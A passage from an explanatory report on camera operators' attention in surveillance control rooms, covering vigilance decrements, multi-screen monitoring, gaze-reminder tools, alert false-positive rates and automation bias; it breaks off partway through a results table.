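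Researchers disagree about why the change happens. Some theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. Grier and colleagues (2003) support this view by pointing out that people find vigilance tasks demanding and often stressful, which would be unexpected if they were merely under-aroused. Rival theories blame underload, meaning that the task is so dull that people get bored, their minds wander and they respond without thinking. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch could restore performance, which fits boredom slightly better because taking a call is not resting. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings.

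People often start a watch expecting more targets than they will get, and they report seeing one less often as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore be the prevalence effect developing over the first half hour. This part should be smaller for operators who have worked in the same room for years, because they already know how little happens there.

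The most relevant study of CCTV operators is *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015). Participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Detection fell over time among novices and "generalist" operators. Among specialists, it held steady for the first hour and then improved.

The specialists' result suggests that the decrement is not inevitable, but the result needs replication. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014), a related paper, used a 90-minute video with 42 operators and 31 novices. If the samples were similar, the specialists were a subset of only a few dozen operators. People who choose or stay in specialist surveillance work may also have been better at long watches to begin with.

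### The 20-minute claim

Security companies often say that after about 20 minutes of watching, operators miss most of what happens. The usual source is a 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, available from the Office of Justice Programs. It describes experiments that Sandia National Laboratories had run for the US Department of Energy about 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for several hours a day, looking for particular events. According to the guide, after 20 minutes "the attention of most individuals has degenerated to well below acceptable levels".

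The passage doesn't identify the experiments or give the number of participants, the method of measuring attention, the level considered acceptable, or a miss rate. The guide advised schools against paying staff to stare at monitors, and a rough statement was enough for that purpose. It made an exception for short periods when staff expect a particular crime, such as break-ins in a car park at lunchtime.

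Later versions of the claim are more precise but have no better evidence. *The Human Ceiling*, published by a company that sells video-analysis software, replaces the guide's "attention" with "detection". It also cites Mackworth's 1948 paper, although his participants were watching a dial. An article in Asia Pacific Security Magazine cites unnamed "studies" for a 95 per cent drop in effectiveness after about 22 minutes with two cameras.

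That figure is hard to reconcile with the research on CCTV. If events were spread evenly over a 90-minute video, someone who caught all of them for the first 22 minutes and 5 per cent after that would catch about 28 per cent overall. Donald's participants, many of them novices, caught half. In *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, Donald also mentions a claim that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes, but she calls it anecdotal and notes that nobody had linked it to detection.

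Detection often falls noticeably within half an hour, so the claim is partly true, but that drop is far short of missing nearly everything.

### Shift length and breaks

The 20-minute claim is of little use in deciding how long a shift should be. According to an article on the trade site Security Informed, 12-hour shifts are the norm in monitoring centres, usually four days on and four off, and the last three hours are the dangerous ones. The point about the last three hours is plausible, but it is an industry opinion about tiredness, whereas the vigilance decrement appears in rested people within an hour.

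Official advice is no more specific to camera work. In a report for the British Home Office, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend following ergonomic standards to limit vigilance decrements in people reviewing recorded footage. They base this advice on those general standards rather than on a count of what operators miss in each hour of a shift. The experiments described here don't provide such a count either. Sandia's participants watched for several hours a day, but the school guide doesn't give their miss rates, and the other experiments with surveillance video lasted two hours at most.

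The evidence for breaks within a shift is better. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement. Breaks make sense on either theory, since they rest people and relieve boredom.

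Rotating operators between watching and other duties should help for the same reasons, although the evidence is indirect. Many operators already get frequent interruptions from radio calls and alarms, so they may suffer less from the vigilance decrement than people in a laboratory do, but the interruptions also make them look away from the screens.

In all of these experiments, people knew what the target was. A rested operator is presumably more likely to be watching when something unexpected happens, but a break gives them no reason to look for it. In the pirate experiment, 42 minutes of waiting made no clear difference to who noticed the woman.

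### Practice threats

If people miss targets because the targets are rare, managers could add fake ones. A Carnegie Mellon study described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) is the closest test of this idea with surveillance video. After half an hour of training, 108 people spent two hours watching a screen divided into four views. The views came from ten places inside a building and changed every minute. Participants spent most of their time counting and classifying the hats people wore, but also had to click to summon the police if they saw a threat. The video showed two threats to one group of 36, nine to another and 25 to the third.

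The group that was shown two threats missed about 45 per cent of them, and the group that was shown 25 threats missed 25 per cent. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Judith Gelernter, who presented the findings, called this inattentional blindness. That label is understandable because participants were counting hats, but they had learned what threats to look for, so the difference between the groups is better described as a prevalence effect.

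The result for the first group depends on only two events, which may have been harder to spot than the average event among the 25. The study also didn't separate practice threats from real ones. It shows that people detect threats better when threats are common, and Gelernter infers that simulated threats would help operators notice real ones.

Airports already use a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was fictional. Many countries require it, mainly for training screeners and checking their individual performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) think it may also directly improve the detection of real threats, and tested the principle with letters in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

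In one experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T that appeared in a tenth of them. Adding 50 practice displays, all containing a T, helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays, with hardly any false alarms. With the practice displays included, a quarter of all displays contained a T.

The second experiment shows the method's main weakness. Another 160 people looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the practice displays, the more its detection improved, and a letter that never appeared there didn't benefit at all. Eye tracking in a third experiment found that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had practised most, which may explain the difference.

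Practice threats therefore help operators notice the kinds of threat that someone chose to include, and perhaps others that look much like them. Fake knife attacks might help an operator notice a real one, but these results give no reason to think they would help the operator notice a man collapsing at a bus stop. The fake attacks could even draw the operator's eyes away from him.

If one clip in 1,000 shows a real incident, a control room would need to add about 110 fake incidents for each real one to raise the share of clips showing an incident to a tenth. Operators would have to check every fake, on top of any software alerts, most of which may also be false alarms.

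In her thesis, Donald proposes a version for CCTV, in which software inserts graphic objects into the video for operators to find. In airports, the purpose is largely for screeners to find the inserted image, whereas Donald wants the objects to keep operators engaged with the screen so that they detect real events. She argues that pictures related to the target behaviours would give operators a useful attentional set and that unrelated pictures would probably distract them. If she is right, this method also depends on a list of target behaviours.

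Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker's group adds that showing people the parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at made no difference. Adding a second reader has had mixed results, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

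Training that does not focus on particular targets might help people notice threats that nobody has listed. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports better sensitivity after this kind of training, in which people learn harmless objects so well that anything else should stand out. This may be easier with luggage, which mostly contains the same few kinds of thing, than with a street, where harmless people often behave oddly.

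## Dividing attention among many screens

Most of the experiments on rare events gave people one display to search, but a camera operator also has to decide which display to look at. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so someone facing a wall of monitors can examine only one or two pictures at a time and has to glance at the rest.

Control rooms often display many pictures at once in the hope that operators will notice something at the edge of their vision, but this is less likely than it sounds. *Searching in CCTV*, a 2021 paper on video walls, reports that people can identify the kind of scene in a picture 70 degrees from where they are looking. It is uncertain whether they can still do so when other scenes surround the picture, as on a video wall.

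The two Dundee operators mostly watched their desk monitors and switched cameras slowly. Stainer and colleagues found that one called up a new camera every 27 seconds on average and the other every 62 seconds. Even if neither looked at any camera twice, the faster operator would need 45 minutes to view all 100, and the slower one an hour and three quarters. They looked at the wall for only about one to four seconds at a time, and may have used it mainly to find pictures to bring up on the desk monitor. At a typical moment, the pair were closely watching only two of the 100 cameras.

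Faster switching also has a drawback, because an operator needs a moment to work out what is going on in each new picture. Schreibers and colleagues describe a study by Dubbeld of a control room where three operators (two at night) shared 1,100 camera views. The operators glanced at pictures and switched often. After reporting an incident to the police, they turned straight to other cameras instead of waiting for officers to arrive, because those cameras would otherwise have gone unchecked for too long.

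### How many pictures a person can watch

In 1973 Tickner and Poulton tested people watching up to 16 prison-camera pictures at once, all showing a lot of movement. According to Stainer and colleagues, people detected 83 per cent of suspicious events with 4 pictures, 84 per cent with 9 and 64 per cent with 16.

Other research suggests that performance already suffers at four pictures. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a 2005 study by van Voorthuijsen and colleagues, who filmed actors performing scripted events in public places, as evidence that performance declines when people monitor four scenes at once. Tickner and Poulton's finding could also be right, because their figures start at four pictures and don't show how much performance drops between one and four. Schreibers and her co-authors describe a traffic-control trial in which ten operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder. Checking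 one picture at a time took the operators somewhat longer than checking four on a split screen, but they found the objects more reliably.

The amount of movement matters too. Based on field experiments on road and rail, Wood and Clarke recommended at most nine pictures for general surveillance if the pictures show considerable movement, and at most sixteen if they show little. The limit of nine fits Tickner and Poulton's results well.

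Observers must look longer to spot small or distant events. In Tickner and Poulton's *Remote monitoring of motorways using closed-circuit television*, 12 police officers and 84 civilians watched one-hour films of the M1, either one film or three at once, and looked for vehicles parked on the hard shoulder. They reported over 75 per cent of incidents up to 440 yards (400 metres) away, but under 45 per cent of those at 660 yards (600 metres) or more. The police officers did better than the civilians. Tickner and Poulton concluded that someone watching several films should look at each one long enough to spot a distant vehicle, but not so long that they report a near one on another film late. Operators with dozens of cameras face the same trade-off, and if they hurry they will mostly find events that are large or close to the camera.

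Adding pictures usually also adds more to look at, so these experiments don't show which of the two causes the difficulty. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017), in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, tried to separate them. They showed students photographs of city centres that alternated between two versions, with a short blank in between. One version lacked a single object, such as a van or a chimney, and the students had to find it. The students found 99 per cent of the changes within four and a half minutes when the screen showed one photograph, 92 per cent when it showed four, and 73 per cent when it showed nine.

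A second experiment used only one photograph at a time. Splitting it into four separate windows or enlarging it to four times the area made no difference to how well people found the change. When three quarters of its content was removed, people found every change, compared with about 92 per cent in the complete photograph. In a third experiment, people did equally well whether four windows showed parts of one place or four unrelated places. Stainer and colleagues concluded that the amount of visual information matters more than the number of scenes. If this is right, four empty corridors could be easier to watch than one crowded market, and a rule about the number of screens per operator will be only a rough guide.

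Two further experiments showed that changes among nine photographs could be much easier to notice. When a grey rectangle marked the right photograph beforehand, people found every change, as quickly among nine photographs as with one. People also noticed the disappearance of an object of central interest among nine photographs faster than that of an object of marginal interest among four.

These experiments tested small groups of students looking at still photographs, and the blanks had the same effect as the gaps on monitors that cycle through cameras. Changes in continuous video should be easier to spot. The experiments also measured change blindness rather than inattentional blindness. Hodgetts and her co-authors cite a 2011 study of inattentional blindness by Finnegan, in which people were more likely to miss obvious objects as the number of screens increased.

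### A model of where people look

Christopher Wickens and other researchers in aviation psychology developed a model called SEEV to predict where pilots look. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. A later version, NSEEV, also predicts whether pilots notice an event, which is what the N stands for. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe the four influences as additive, each with its own weight, and effort counts against looking at a place:

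P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the attractiveness of an area A, such as one camera's picture. Salience (S) is how much the area stands out from its surroundings. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes there, which grows with distance. Expectancy (EX) is how likely the observer thinks something new is to appear there, which depends largely on how often things change in that area. Value (V) is how much it matters to see an event there, or how serious it would be to miss one. The lower-case letters are the weights. P(A) can exceed 1, so it is not a true probability, though it is often called one. The share of looks that an area receives is its attractiveness divided by the total for all areas.

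Suppose an operator has two pictures, a busy car park near the middle of the wall and the quiet back door of a warehouse at the edge. These scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented:

| Picture | S | EF | EX | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy car park | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Quiet back door | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If salience and effort have a weight of 0.5, and expectancy and value a weight of 1, then:

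P(car park) = 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.4

P(back door) = 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7

The operator gives two thirds of looks to the car park and one third to the back door, even though a break-in at the door would matter twice as much as trouble in the car park. With 20 pictures that each draw as much attention as the car park, the door's share falls to 0.7 out of 28.7, or 2.4 per cent, which is about one and a half seconds of every minute.

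If a man starts to force the door and this raises its salience to 0.6, its attractiveness rises to 0.9 but its share to only 3.1 per cent. A warning that burglars are in the area would have a larger effect if it raised expectancy from 0.1 to 0.8, because the door would then be as attractive as the car park and get nearly 5 per cent. These results depend on the invented numbers, and a much heavier weight for salience would reverse the order. But they show how an operator can fail to look at a visible break-in when many other pictures are busier.

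NSEEV predicts noticing by simulating eyes that move around the display about twice a second. The model counts an event as missed if the eyes don't land on it within 7.5 seconds, or about 15 looks. If each look is independent and has a 3.1 per cent chance of landing on the door, the chance that all 15 miss it is 0.969¹⁵, or 62 per cent. A real break-in may last longer than 7.5 seconds. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm basis for that limit except that it fitted the data best.

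The model predicts fairly well where pilots look in the cockpit. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a Boeing 747 simulator. To test its predictions about noticing, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. For events outside the window, they missed 50 per cent of those that came as a complete surprise and 23 per cent of those that followed an earlier surprise.

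The researchers compared the model's predictions with pilots' miss rates in six conditions. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points, and the correlation was 0.73. However, with only six conditions, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The model also underestimated how much complete surprise raises the miss rate.

In 2017, Hodgetts and colleagues recommended NSEEV as a framework for surveillance research but noted that nobody had directly applied it in that field. For a control room, the framework is more useful for explaining what competes for operators' visual attention than for calculating how many incidents they will miss.

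### What operators expect to see

Expectancy explains why the Dundee operators watched nightclubs at night and hardly ever in mid-morning. This is sensible with so many cameras and so little time. But an operator who expects one thing is less ready for others. In an example from Hodgetts and her co-authors, operators watching for fights between rival fans after a sports event may be slower to notice a pickpocket or a fire.

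Operators' expectations can also be wrong, and their experience may not correct them. Stainer and colleagues suggested in the Dundee study that operators may learn to prefer cameras on which they have found trouble before. An operator who mostly watches nightclubs will mostly find trouble at nightclubs, which seems to confirm the choice. The operator learns about trouble on a camera that nobody opens only if someone else reports it.

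Operators can also watch some people more than others. Hodgetts and colleagues cite research by Norris and Armstrong (1997), who found that operators frequently targeted young men. Smith (2004) observed operators on a British college campus paying particular attention to young men in hooded sweatshirts, baseball caps or puffer jackets, whom the operators might associate with criminal subcultures. Hodgetts and her colleagues attribute this to personal prejudice and think it may get worse when operators are overloaded, because people under pressure rely more on rules of thumb.

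Even if young men are involved in more street violence, clothing is a poor guide to which of them is about to become violent. While an operator follows a teenager in a hood from camera to camera, a more serious incident may be happening on another screen. Watching for young troublemakers is especially unhelpful for finding people who need help. "Concern for safety" was the most common category of incident in Enfield, and an operator focused on young troublemakers has little reason to open the camera that shows an elderly woman wandering along a main road at night.

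Operators on Smith's campus had almost no chance to find out whether they were watching the right people. In three weeks of round-the-clock monitoring, they detected no incidents on any of the 11 cameras.

### Reminding operators of neglected cameras

If operators miss events because they keep returning to the same few video feeds, software that tracks their eyes could remind them of the others. Marois and colleagues describe an early version called EyeFrame, which Taylor and colleagues tested in 2015. Participants directed between four and ten semi-autonomous agents in a simulated search and rescue task, with a separate map for each agent. EyeFrame put a red frame around the maps they had neglected most. Participants rescued more targets with EyeFrame, especially when managing more than six agents.

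Scantracker applies the idea to security cameras. Its latest version runs on a mixed-reality headset, which tracks the wearer's gaze and displays three kinds of notice over their view of the room.

**Neglected camera.** Yellow chevrons flash around a camera that the operator hasn't inspected for ten minutes. A camera counts as inspected if at least 80 per cent of the operator's recorded gaze during one second falls on it. The chevrons disappear when the operator looks at the camera, or after 40 seconds.

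**Attentional tunnelling** means staying on one screen or problem so long that others go unchecked. One system shows an orange bar around a camera's picture for three seconds if at least 80 per cent of the operator's gaze over two minutes falls on that camera. Pilots have a similar problem. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 55 per cent of completely unexpected events outside the window when an instrument drew their route as a three-dimensional path, and 33 per cent when they didn't have one.

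To detect falling vigilance, Scantracker records how the operator's eyes move during the first ten minutes. If the operator later makes markedly fewer, shorter or slower looks, it shows a picture of a clipboard and a cup of coffee to suggest closing their eyes for ten seconds. Looking at the desk monitors delays this notice, so that reading an email doesn't set it off.

In 2018 Tremblay and colleagues tested Scantracker in a simulated city with eight camera feeds, six of which were visible at once. People who received its notices scanned the feeds more efficiently than a control group but didn't detect more incidents, such as fires and fights. Neglect may not have been much of a problem with only eight feeds, so the simulation is not a strong test of what the software could do in a large control room.

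In April 2026, Marois and colleagues published a field test of Scantracker on the 60-camera wall at Quebec City's airport. Ten operators took part, four with Scantracker and six without. The researchers assigned them by shift rather than at random. Operators with the headset could turn off any notice they disliked. The ten operators completed 25 sessions in total, each about an hour long.

Operators who used Scantracker rated the neglected-camera notice an average of 4.0 out of 10 for usefulness, the vigilance notice 3.6 and the tunnelling notice 2.3. All three ratings were lower than in an earlier laboratory study, where the neglected-camera notice scored 7.0. Operators reported similar workloads with and without the headset, but those who wore it rated their own performance lower (6.2 out of 10, compared with 9.4). Marois and colleagues suggest that this was because the notices made operators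 more aware of what they were neglecting. However, few people took part and they worked different shifts, so the difference could just as easily reflect who was in each group.

The operators' comments are more informative than the averages. One said the notices helped them remember the cameras while doing other work on the computer. Another found it hard to concentrate on desk work because they were "constantly waiting for other notifications". Someone also complained of receiving notices about other cameras while trying to watch particular ones.

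This last complaint points to a weakness in the design. Scantracker applies the same ten-minute limit to every camera, so it could remind an operator to check a nightclub at eleven in the morning. The limit helps correct bad habits, such as watching only young men, but it also overrides what operators know about their area. Marois and colleagues propose giving priority to important cameras and showing the neglect notice only while the operator is doing something else. The timing would also need to change for large walls of screens, because Scantracker waits at least two minutes between notices about different cameras. An operator who ignored all 60 cameras would need about two hours to receive a notice for each.

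The field study didn't measure whether operators detected more incidents with Scantracker. Marois and colleagues describe the study as evidence that Scantracker can offer useful assistance, but it supports that claim only in the sense that some operators found the tool useful. The simulation is still the better evidence about detection, and there are good reasons why scanning the screens more evenly might not improve detection.

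Checking a camera helps only if the event is happening at that moment. An operator who inspects each of the 60 cameras for one second every ten minutes would avoid nearly all neglect notices, but a mugging that lasts 30 seconds would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being on screen during one of those looks. A longer event, such as someone lying injured on the ground, would be much more likely to coincide with a look.

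Even a well-timed look may miss an event, because people can look straight at something without noticing it, as many of the radiologists did with the gorilla. Hodgetts and her co-authors point out that NSEEV treats everything the eyes land on as detected. Scantracker similarly counts a second of gaze as an inspection. Hodgetts and her colleagues suggest adding a threshold to NSEEV, so that an event would also have to be sufficiently conspicuous, expected, important or close to the centre of gaze before the simulated operator noticed it.

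The grey rectangle in the change-detection experiment worked so well because people knew something in the marked photograph was changing and kept searching until they found it. An operator who sees Scantracker's yellow chevrons knows only that they haven't looked at that camera for a while. Most cameras show nothing important most of the time, so the operator has little reason to do more than glance at the picture.

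## What alerts do to an operator's attention

An alert is more informative than a reminder to check a neglected camera, because the software raises it only when a feed resembles an event someone wants to catch. It can direct an operator to a feed that nobody would have opened. But alerts also change how operators use the rest of their attention, which can make them miss events they would otherwise have seen.

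### From a score to a decision

The software continually scores each feed on how well it matches a type of event, and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. The score can be as simple as how long a vehicle has stood still. In *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents* (2026), Jeenprasom, Sirikanchittavon and colleagues tested three commercial systems of this kind on six motorway cameras in Florida. The systems tracked vehicles and sent an email when one had stopped for longer than a set time, which the vendors varied between the hard shoulder and the traffic lanes, and between congested and free-flowing roads.

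An alert has to draw the operator away from other work, for example with a sound or a red box around part of a picture. The operator then looks at the feed, decides whether the event is real, and either responds or dismisses the alert.

An alert mainly helps an operator look at the right place, and the operator still has to work out what is happening there. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people photographs and asked whether AI had altered each one. In some, AI had replaced an object with something plausible, such as a dog with a cat, and in others with something absurd, such as a toaster. Webcam eye tracking found no sign that the absurd objects attracted more looks, but people who looked at them were more likely to realise that the picture was fake.

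While an operator is judging a clip flagged by an alert, that judgment is their primary task, and they are as prone to inattentional blindness as someone following a shoplifter on camera. They can't watch the other feeds closely, and may even miss something else in the same picture.

In Florida, checking an incident could also interfere with the software. The systems needed each camera to hold a fixed view, but operators turned the cameras to confirm incidents. A camera returned to its usual view only after nobody had moved it for 15 minutes. Until then, a second breakdown on that stretch of road could easily become an unflagged event, a real event for which the software raises no alert.

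### One real alert in 320

Suppose a control room has 500 cameras, and its software raises one false alert per 10,000 minutes of video from a camera. That is about one false alert per camera per week, which sounds excellent. Suppose also that the room has one serious incident every four days, the French estimate for an operator in a local police station, and that the software detects 90 per cent of them. Then:

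false alerts per day = 500 × 1,440 ÷ 10,000 = 72

real alerts per day = 0.90 ÷ 4 = 0.225

The room gets a false alert every 20 minutes and a real one every four or five days, a ratio of 320 to one. An operator working an eight-hour shift alone will handle 24 alerts and see a real one about once in 13 shifts.

People who hear that a system detects 90 per cent of incidents and seldom raises false alerts may expect most of its alerts to be real. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare incidents are. The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If the room had 33 incidents a day, as Enfield's did under its broad definition, and the software detected 90 per cent of them, nearly three alerts in ten would be real.

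The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the cost if we treat each camera-minute as one trial and assume that the scores follow bell curves. The software's sensitivity is then:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.0001) = 1.28 − (−3.72) = 5.0

Moving the threshold leaves this sensitivity unchanged and trades false alerts for misses:

| False alerts per day | Incidents detected | Incidents missed | Share of alerts that are real |
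|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 97% | 3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 72 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 320 |
| 7.2 | 77% | 23% | 1 in 38 |
| 0.72 | 60% | 40% | 1 in 6 |

A stricter threshold that cut false alerts from 72 a day to 7 would save operators nearly 24,000 checks a year but leave about 12 more events unflagged. Its value depends on how often operators respond to real alerts. If they respond to 80 per cent of real alerts when there are 72 false ones a day, they catch 72 per cent of incidents through alerts (0.90 × 0.80). If they respond to 95 per cent when there are only 7, they catch 73 per cent (0.77 × 0.95), so the main benefit of the stricter threshold would be less work.

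A control room that raises its alert threshold can expect fewer false alerts, but those that remain may be harder to recognise. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 people on false matches from four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Reviewers caught some of the false matches but did worse at stricter thresholds, probably because only people who look very alike get past a strict threshold.

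The assumed detection rate of 90 per cent is optimistic for many cameras. Jeenprasom and colleagues cite a test in which three video systems detected between 21 and 71 per cent of incidents staged in motorway tunnels. In another study they cite, better video quality raised detection from 25 to 80 per cent and also reduced false alerts, a combination that moving the threshold cannot achieve.

In the Florida test, the system that found the most stopped vehicles also raised a relatively high number of false alerts, mostly because of stop-and-go traffic and other things in view, such as glare. Jeenprasom and colleagues couldn't calculate how many incidents the systems missed, because they had recordings only of moments when a system had raised an alert. Control rooms that judge their software by its alerts have a similar problem, because their staff see every false alert but may never hear about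 an event the software didn't flag. They will therefore feel more pressure to raise the alert threshold than to lower it.

### When people stop responding to alerts

Researchers distinguish between two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means responding when the system raises an alert. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

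False alerts mainly affect compliance. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. People then trust the alarms less, respond more slowly, or don't respond at all. This is often called the cry-wolf effect, or alert fatigue when the number of alerts wears people down. An operator in the example control room would also face the prevalence effect, since 320 of every 321 alerts are false.

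Two equally accurate automated aids can give people different reasons to distrust them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* describes a mine-detection task with two aids. The first raised 12 false alarms per 50 harmless trials and missed 5 of every 50 mines. The second raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines. Both were right on 83 per cent of trials, with a d′ of about 2. Users of the first aid have more reason to double-check its alarms, while users of the second have more reason to keep searching when there is no alarm.

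A manager can use this distinction when choosing an alert threshold. If operators have no time to search the video themselves, a system that often misses events is dangerous because nobody else will find them. If operators do search actively, they may catch some of what the system misses, but too many false alerts would take up the time they need to search.

The evidence for alert fatigue is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which drivers responded about as often at different false-alarm rates. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own second experiment, which included false alarms, people watching road scenes ignored both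 the more and the less reliable warnings.

These experiments may not apply well to a room where real alerts are extremely rare. Even with the false-alarm-prone aid in the mine task, 45 of every 57 alarms were correct. An operator for whom only one alert in 320 is real has far less reason to take the next one seriously.

A list of alerts could help operators catch up on those that arrived while they were busy. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a military tool that does this for radar displays by recording every change in a table. But the table fills quickly with unimportant changes, and working through it may take more effort than doing without the tool. In a control room, a list would be more useful if it put the most urgent alerts first, although the software might then rank a real emergency below less serious events.

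### When people stop searching

Automation complacency means checking a system's work less because it is usually right. For example, an operator may stop looking at a railway platform because the software has always flagged people on the tracks. Automation bias means following a system's output, or the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator may see smoke but assume it is harmless because there is no fire alert.

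Parasuraman and Manzey's widely cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs in both experts and novices when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Camera operators work in these conditions, since they have many other duties while the software runs. An operator with too much to do saves time by checking less where checking seems least necessary, usually where the software has been reliable, so complacency in these conditions isn't simply laziness.

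The best evidence that this causes misses comes from computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which untrained people searched mammograms for cancers. Correct marks helped them find more cancers, but they missed many more when the software marked the wrong place or nothing. Kunar and her co-authors blamed over-reliance on the marks.

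The design of Kunar's 2022 experiments shows why people would come to rely on the marks. In each condition, participants searched 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. A red box marked 60 of the cancers correctly, another 20 images with cancers had the box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on healthy images. An image without a box had only a 3 per cent chance of containing a cancer (20 out of 695), compared with 10 per cent for images overall. Someone who noticed this would reasonably search the unmarked images less carefully, but would then be more likely to miss the 20 cancers in them.

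Operators are more likely to miss unflagged events when the alert software is good. The more incidents it flags, the fewer remain in the unflagged feeds, and the less operators gain by searching them. Focusing on alerts may still be a good use of time over a year, but an operator who has stopped searching the other feeds can no longer independently catch what the software misses.

Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched an image on their own before seeing the boxes marking possible cancers than when the boxes were there from the start. They also raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the boxes, they did so on only 34 per cent of trials, so offering help may not be enough.

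People may search an image less thoroughly if they know that marks will be added to it afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on this first search than when they expected no marks.

A control room can't easily copy this procedure, since operators can't search 500 live feeds before looking at an urgent alert. It is more practical for recorded footage, where an investigator looking for a suspect could watch a clip once without the software's suggestions and then check them. In live work, one operator could patrol cameras without seeing alerts while another handles them, but this requires at least two people on shift.

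Automation bias can also affect how people judge a picture they are already looking at. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

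A smaller effect appears in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, where people gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. Answering first may have protected participants from the AI's errors, as it seems to have done for Kunar's participants, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

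People don't always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the radiologist's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. But final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0) because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

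The same paper describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. The new arrangement detected about as many cancers as before with half as many human reads, but 38 per cent more cases needed a further decision. The AI read the scans independently, so the remaining radiologist still had to search each one. A camera operator who waits for alerts searches much less.

### Experiments with surveillance displays

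An operator can use alerts more sensibly if the software shows a confidence level with each one. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2009), in *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems*, tested this with a partly automated CCTV system. Reliable confidence information reduced operators' workload, but there was no evidence that making the system more accurate did.

In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013), the same researchers later used a simulated system for detecting and tracking people. They measured workload, reliance on the system, and spare mental capacity, which they gauged by performance on a secondary task. Reliable confidence information again reduced workload and left people with more spare capacity. That could help operators notice other events, but a measure of spare capacity doesn't show how many they catch.

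Confidence figures shown with alerts also have to account for how rare incidents are. In the example control room, accurate figures would average about 0.3 per cent. Operators might ignore numbers that low, but showing 90 per cent for most alerts would badly mislead them. Ranking the alerts could be more useful, since an operator with three waiting mainly needs to know which to open first.

Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015), in *Hotspot*, tried to make unreliable alerts easier to check. Their display shows all the camera feeds around the edge of a large screen and copies any flagged feed into a panel near the middle, where operators can compare alerts without looking back and forth across the screen. The original feeds stay in their usual places, so operators can still follow someone from one camera to the next.

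The researchers tested Hotspot against a plain display and one that put red boxes around detected events. Fourteen people with no surveillance experience watched 16 simulated videos of street junctions for two minutes at a time. They had to click on videos in which someone dropped a suspicious bag, walked on the grass, or wore a black suit and hat. Each event lasted five seconds.

People did worst without alerts in all four scenarios. In the two scenarios with sensitive software, the results were:

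| Real events | Real events flagged | False alerts | Found with red boxes | Found with Hotspot |
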